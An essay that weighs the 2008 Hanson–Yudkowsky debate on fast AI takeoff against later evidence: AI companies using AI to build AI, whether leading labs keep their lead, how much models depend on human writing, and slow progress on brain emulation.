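By 2026 AI companies were openly using AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of development to its own systems, but that they cannot yet design their successors without people. Cunningham and colleagues report several of the companies' figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.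 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these directly measures faster progress. A program can get longer without getting better, and a hundredfold increase may start from almost nothing. People's own estimates also vary. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the Anthropic figure. An earlier experiment had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

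AI has been a moderately useful research assistant for well over a year, so Christiano was right that mediocre help would come first. Yudkowsky's guess of a month between mediocre and great help looks too short. The evidence also supports Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap from obscurity, since anyone can follow AI companies' progress in the news, but not his expectation in 2008 that human-level AI was still a long way off.

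Yudkowsky can fairly reply that a reactor also does little until it goes critical. The loop has apparently been getting stronger, and it could still cross the threshold. But people could also mistake ordinary growth for a runaway loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up even while each step takes more work, if enough extra workers or better tools make up for it. It counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues over a series of systems.

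Yudkowsky's test from 2008 was whether an AI somewhat past the level of a very smart human would keep improving smoothly. It is hard to say whether this has happened, because recent models are past the human level at some parts of AI research and short of it at others. They generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

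### Whether the leaders got away

Hanson expected innovations to spread, and so far they have. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The two gold-medal announcements in July 2025 are another example.

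Copying has also turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky thought in 2008, when he doubted that AIs with different designs could share what they knew. Most leading companies now use similar designs, and they hire one another's researchers. A company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model without seeing the rival's code. Hanson has probably done better on this than on any of the other larger disagreements.

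But the same delay matters more when progress is faster. If AI research ran three times as fast, a rival four months behind would trail by a year's progress at the recent pace. At ten times the speed, it would trail by more than three years' progress. Whitfill and Wu quote a similar argument from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

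Revenue may also strengthen a company's lead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips for training and research. Hanson's 2008 point about forgone rent still applies to a company that must choose between using its chips to serve customers and using them for research, but less so if revenue from those customers pays for more chips.

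Outsiders also lack some of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, and a company with a much better private model might look only slightly ahead in public. Politics could matter more than a lead of either kind, public or private, since local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

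### What the machines learned from

Language models are strong evidence for Hanson's view that minds depend mostly on content. They learn what people have already worked out about medicine, law and bicycle repair from an enormous amount of human writing, and few of them would be much use without it.

Hanson's choice of example was less successful. He had defended Cyc, whose staff typed in common sense by hand, but language models acquired far more of it by learning to predict text. "Attention Is All You Need", a single paper from 2017, describes their general design, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's handful of insights than to thousands of separate tools. Hanson had reason to think that people built up such knowledge slowly, but because so much of it was already online, a company could train a new model on it in months.

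Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this kind of training memorizes huge numbers of shallow patterns. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was less deeply general than a chimpanzee, and that researchers had yet to find a deeper kind of generality. Later models solved new olympiad problems, so either shallow patterns can solve harder problems than he expected or newer training methods have added something deeper.

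Those newer methods make the evidence harder to interpret. Companies now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models learn from their own attempts, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did. Human content will stay important if this works only for mathematics and code, but if it spreads to most subjects, a future AI may depend on human writing only at the start. Researchers also disagree about what drove recent progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that attributes most algorithmic progress to better data and another that attributes most of it to methods that get more out of existing data.

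### Brains on slides

Hanson's preferred route, copying a human brain, has progressed more slowly. In October 2024 scientists published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many.

A very crude projection puts a complete map of the human brain around 2107. A map of a roundworm's 302 neurons was published in 1986, and the number of mapped neurons doubled nearly nine times between the worm and the fly, or about once every 4.3 years. Reaching the human brain would take a little over 19 more doublings. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and automated microscopes could make mapping much faster. Even a complete map might not be enough to reproduce a brain's behavior in software. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for about four decades and still can't fully simulate its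 behavior, because the map doesn't record how strong each connection is or how it changes.

This clearly favors Yudkowsky, who expected someone to build another kind of AI before emulations. Emulations could still arrive before any AI that can do everything a person can if progress on language models stalled for several decades.

Hanson's economics has held up better than his choice of technology. A company can copy a trained language model as easily as it could copy an em, and competition between copies could push wages down much as he described in 1994. But an em would begin as a particular person, with that person's attachments and fears, and Hanson relied on this when he applied ordinary social science to a world of ems. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and can imitate many of them, but it is much less clear which of their motives it shares.
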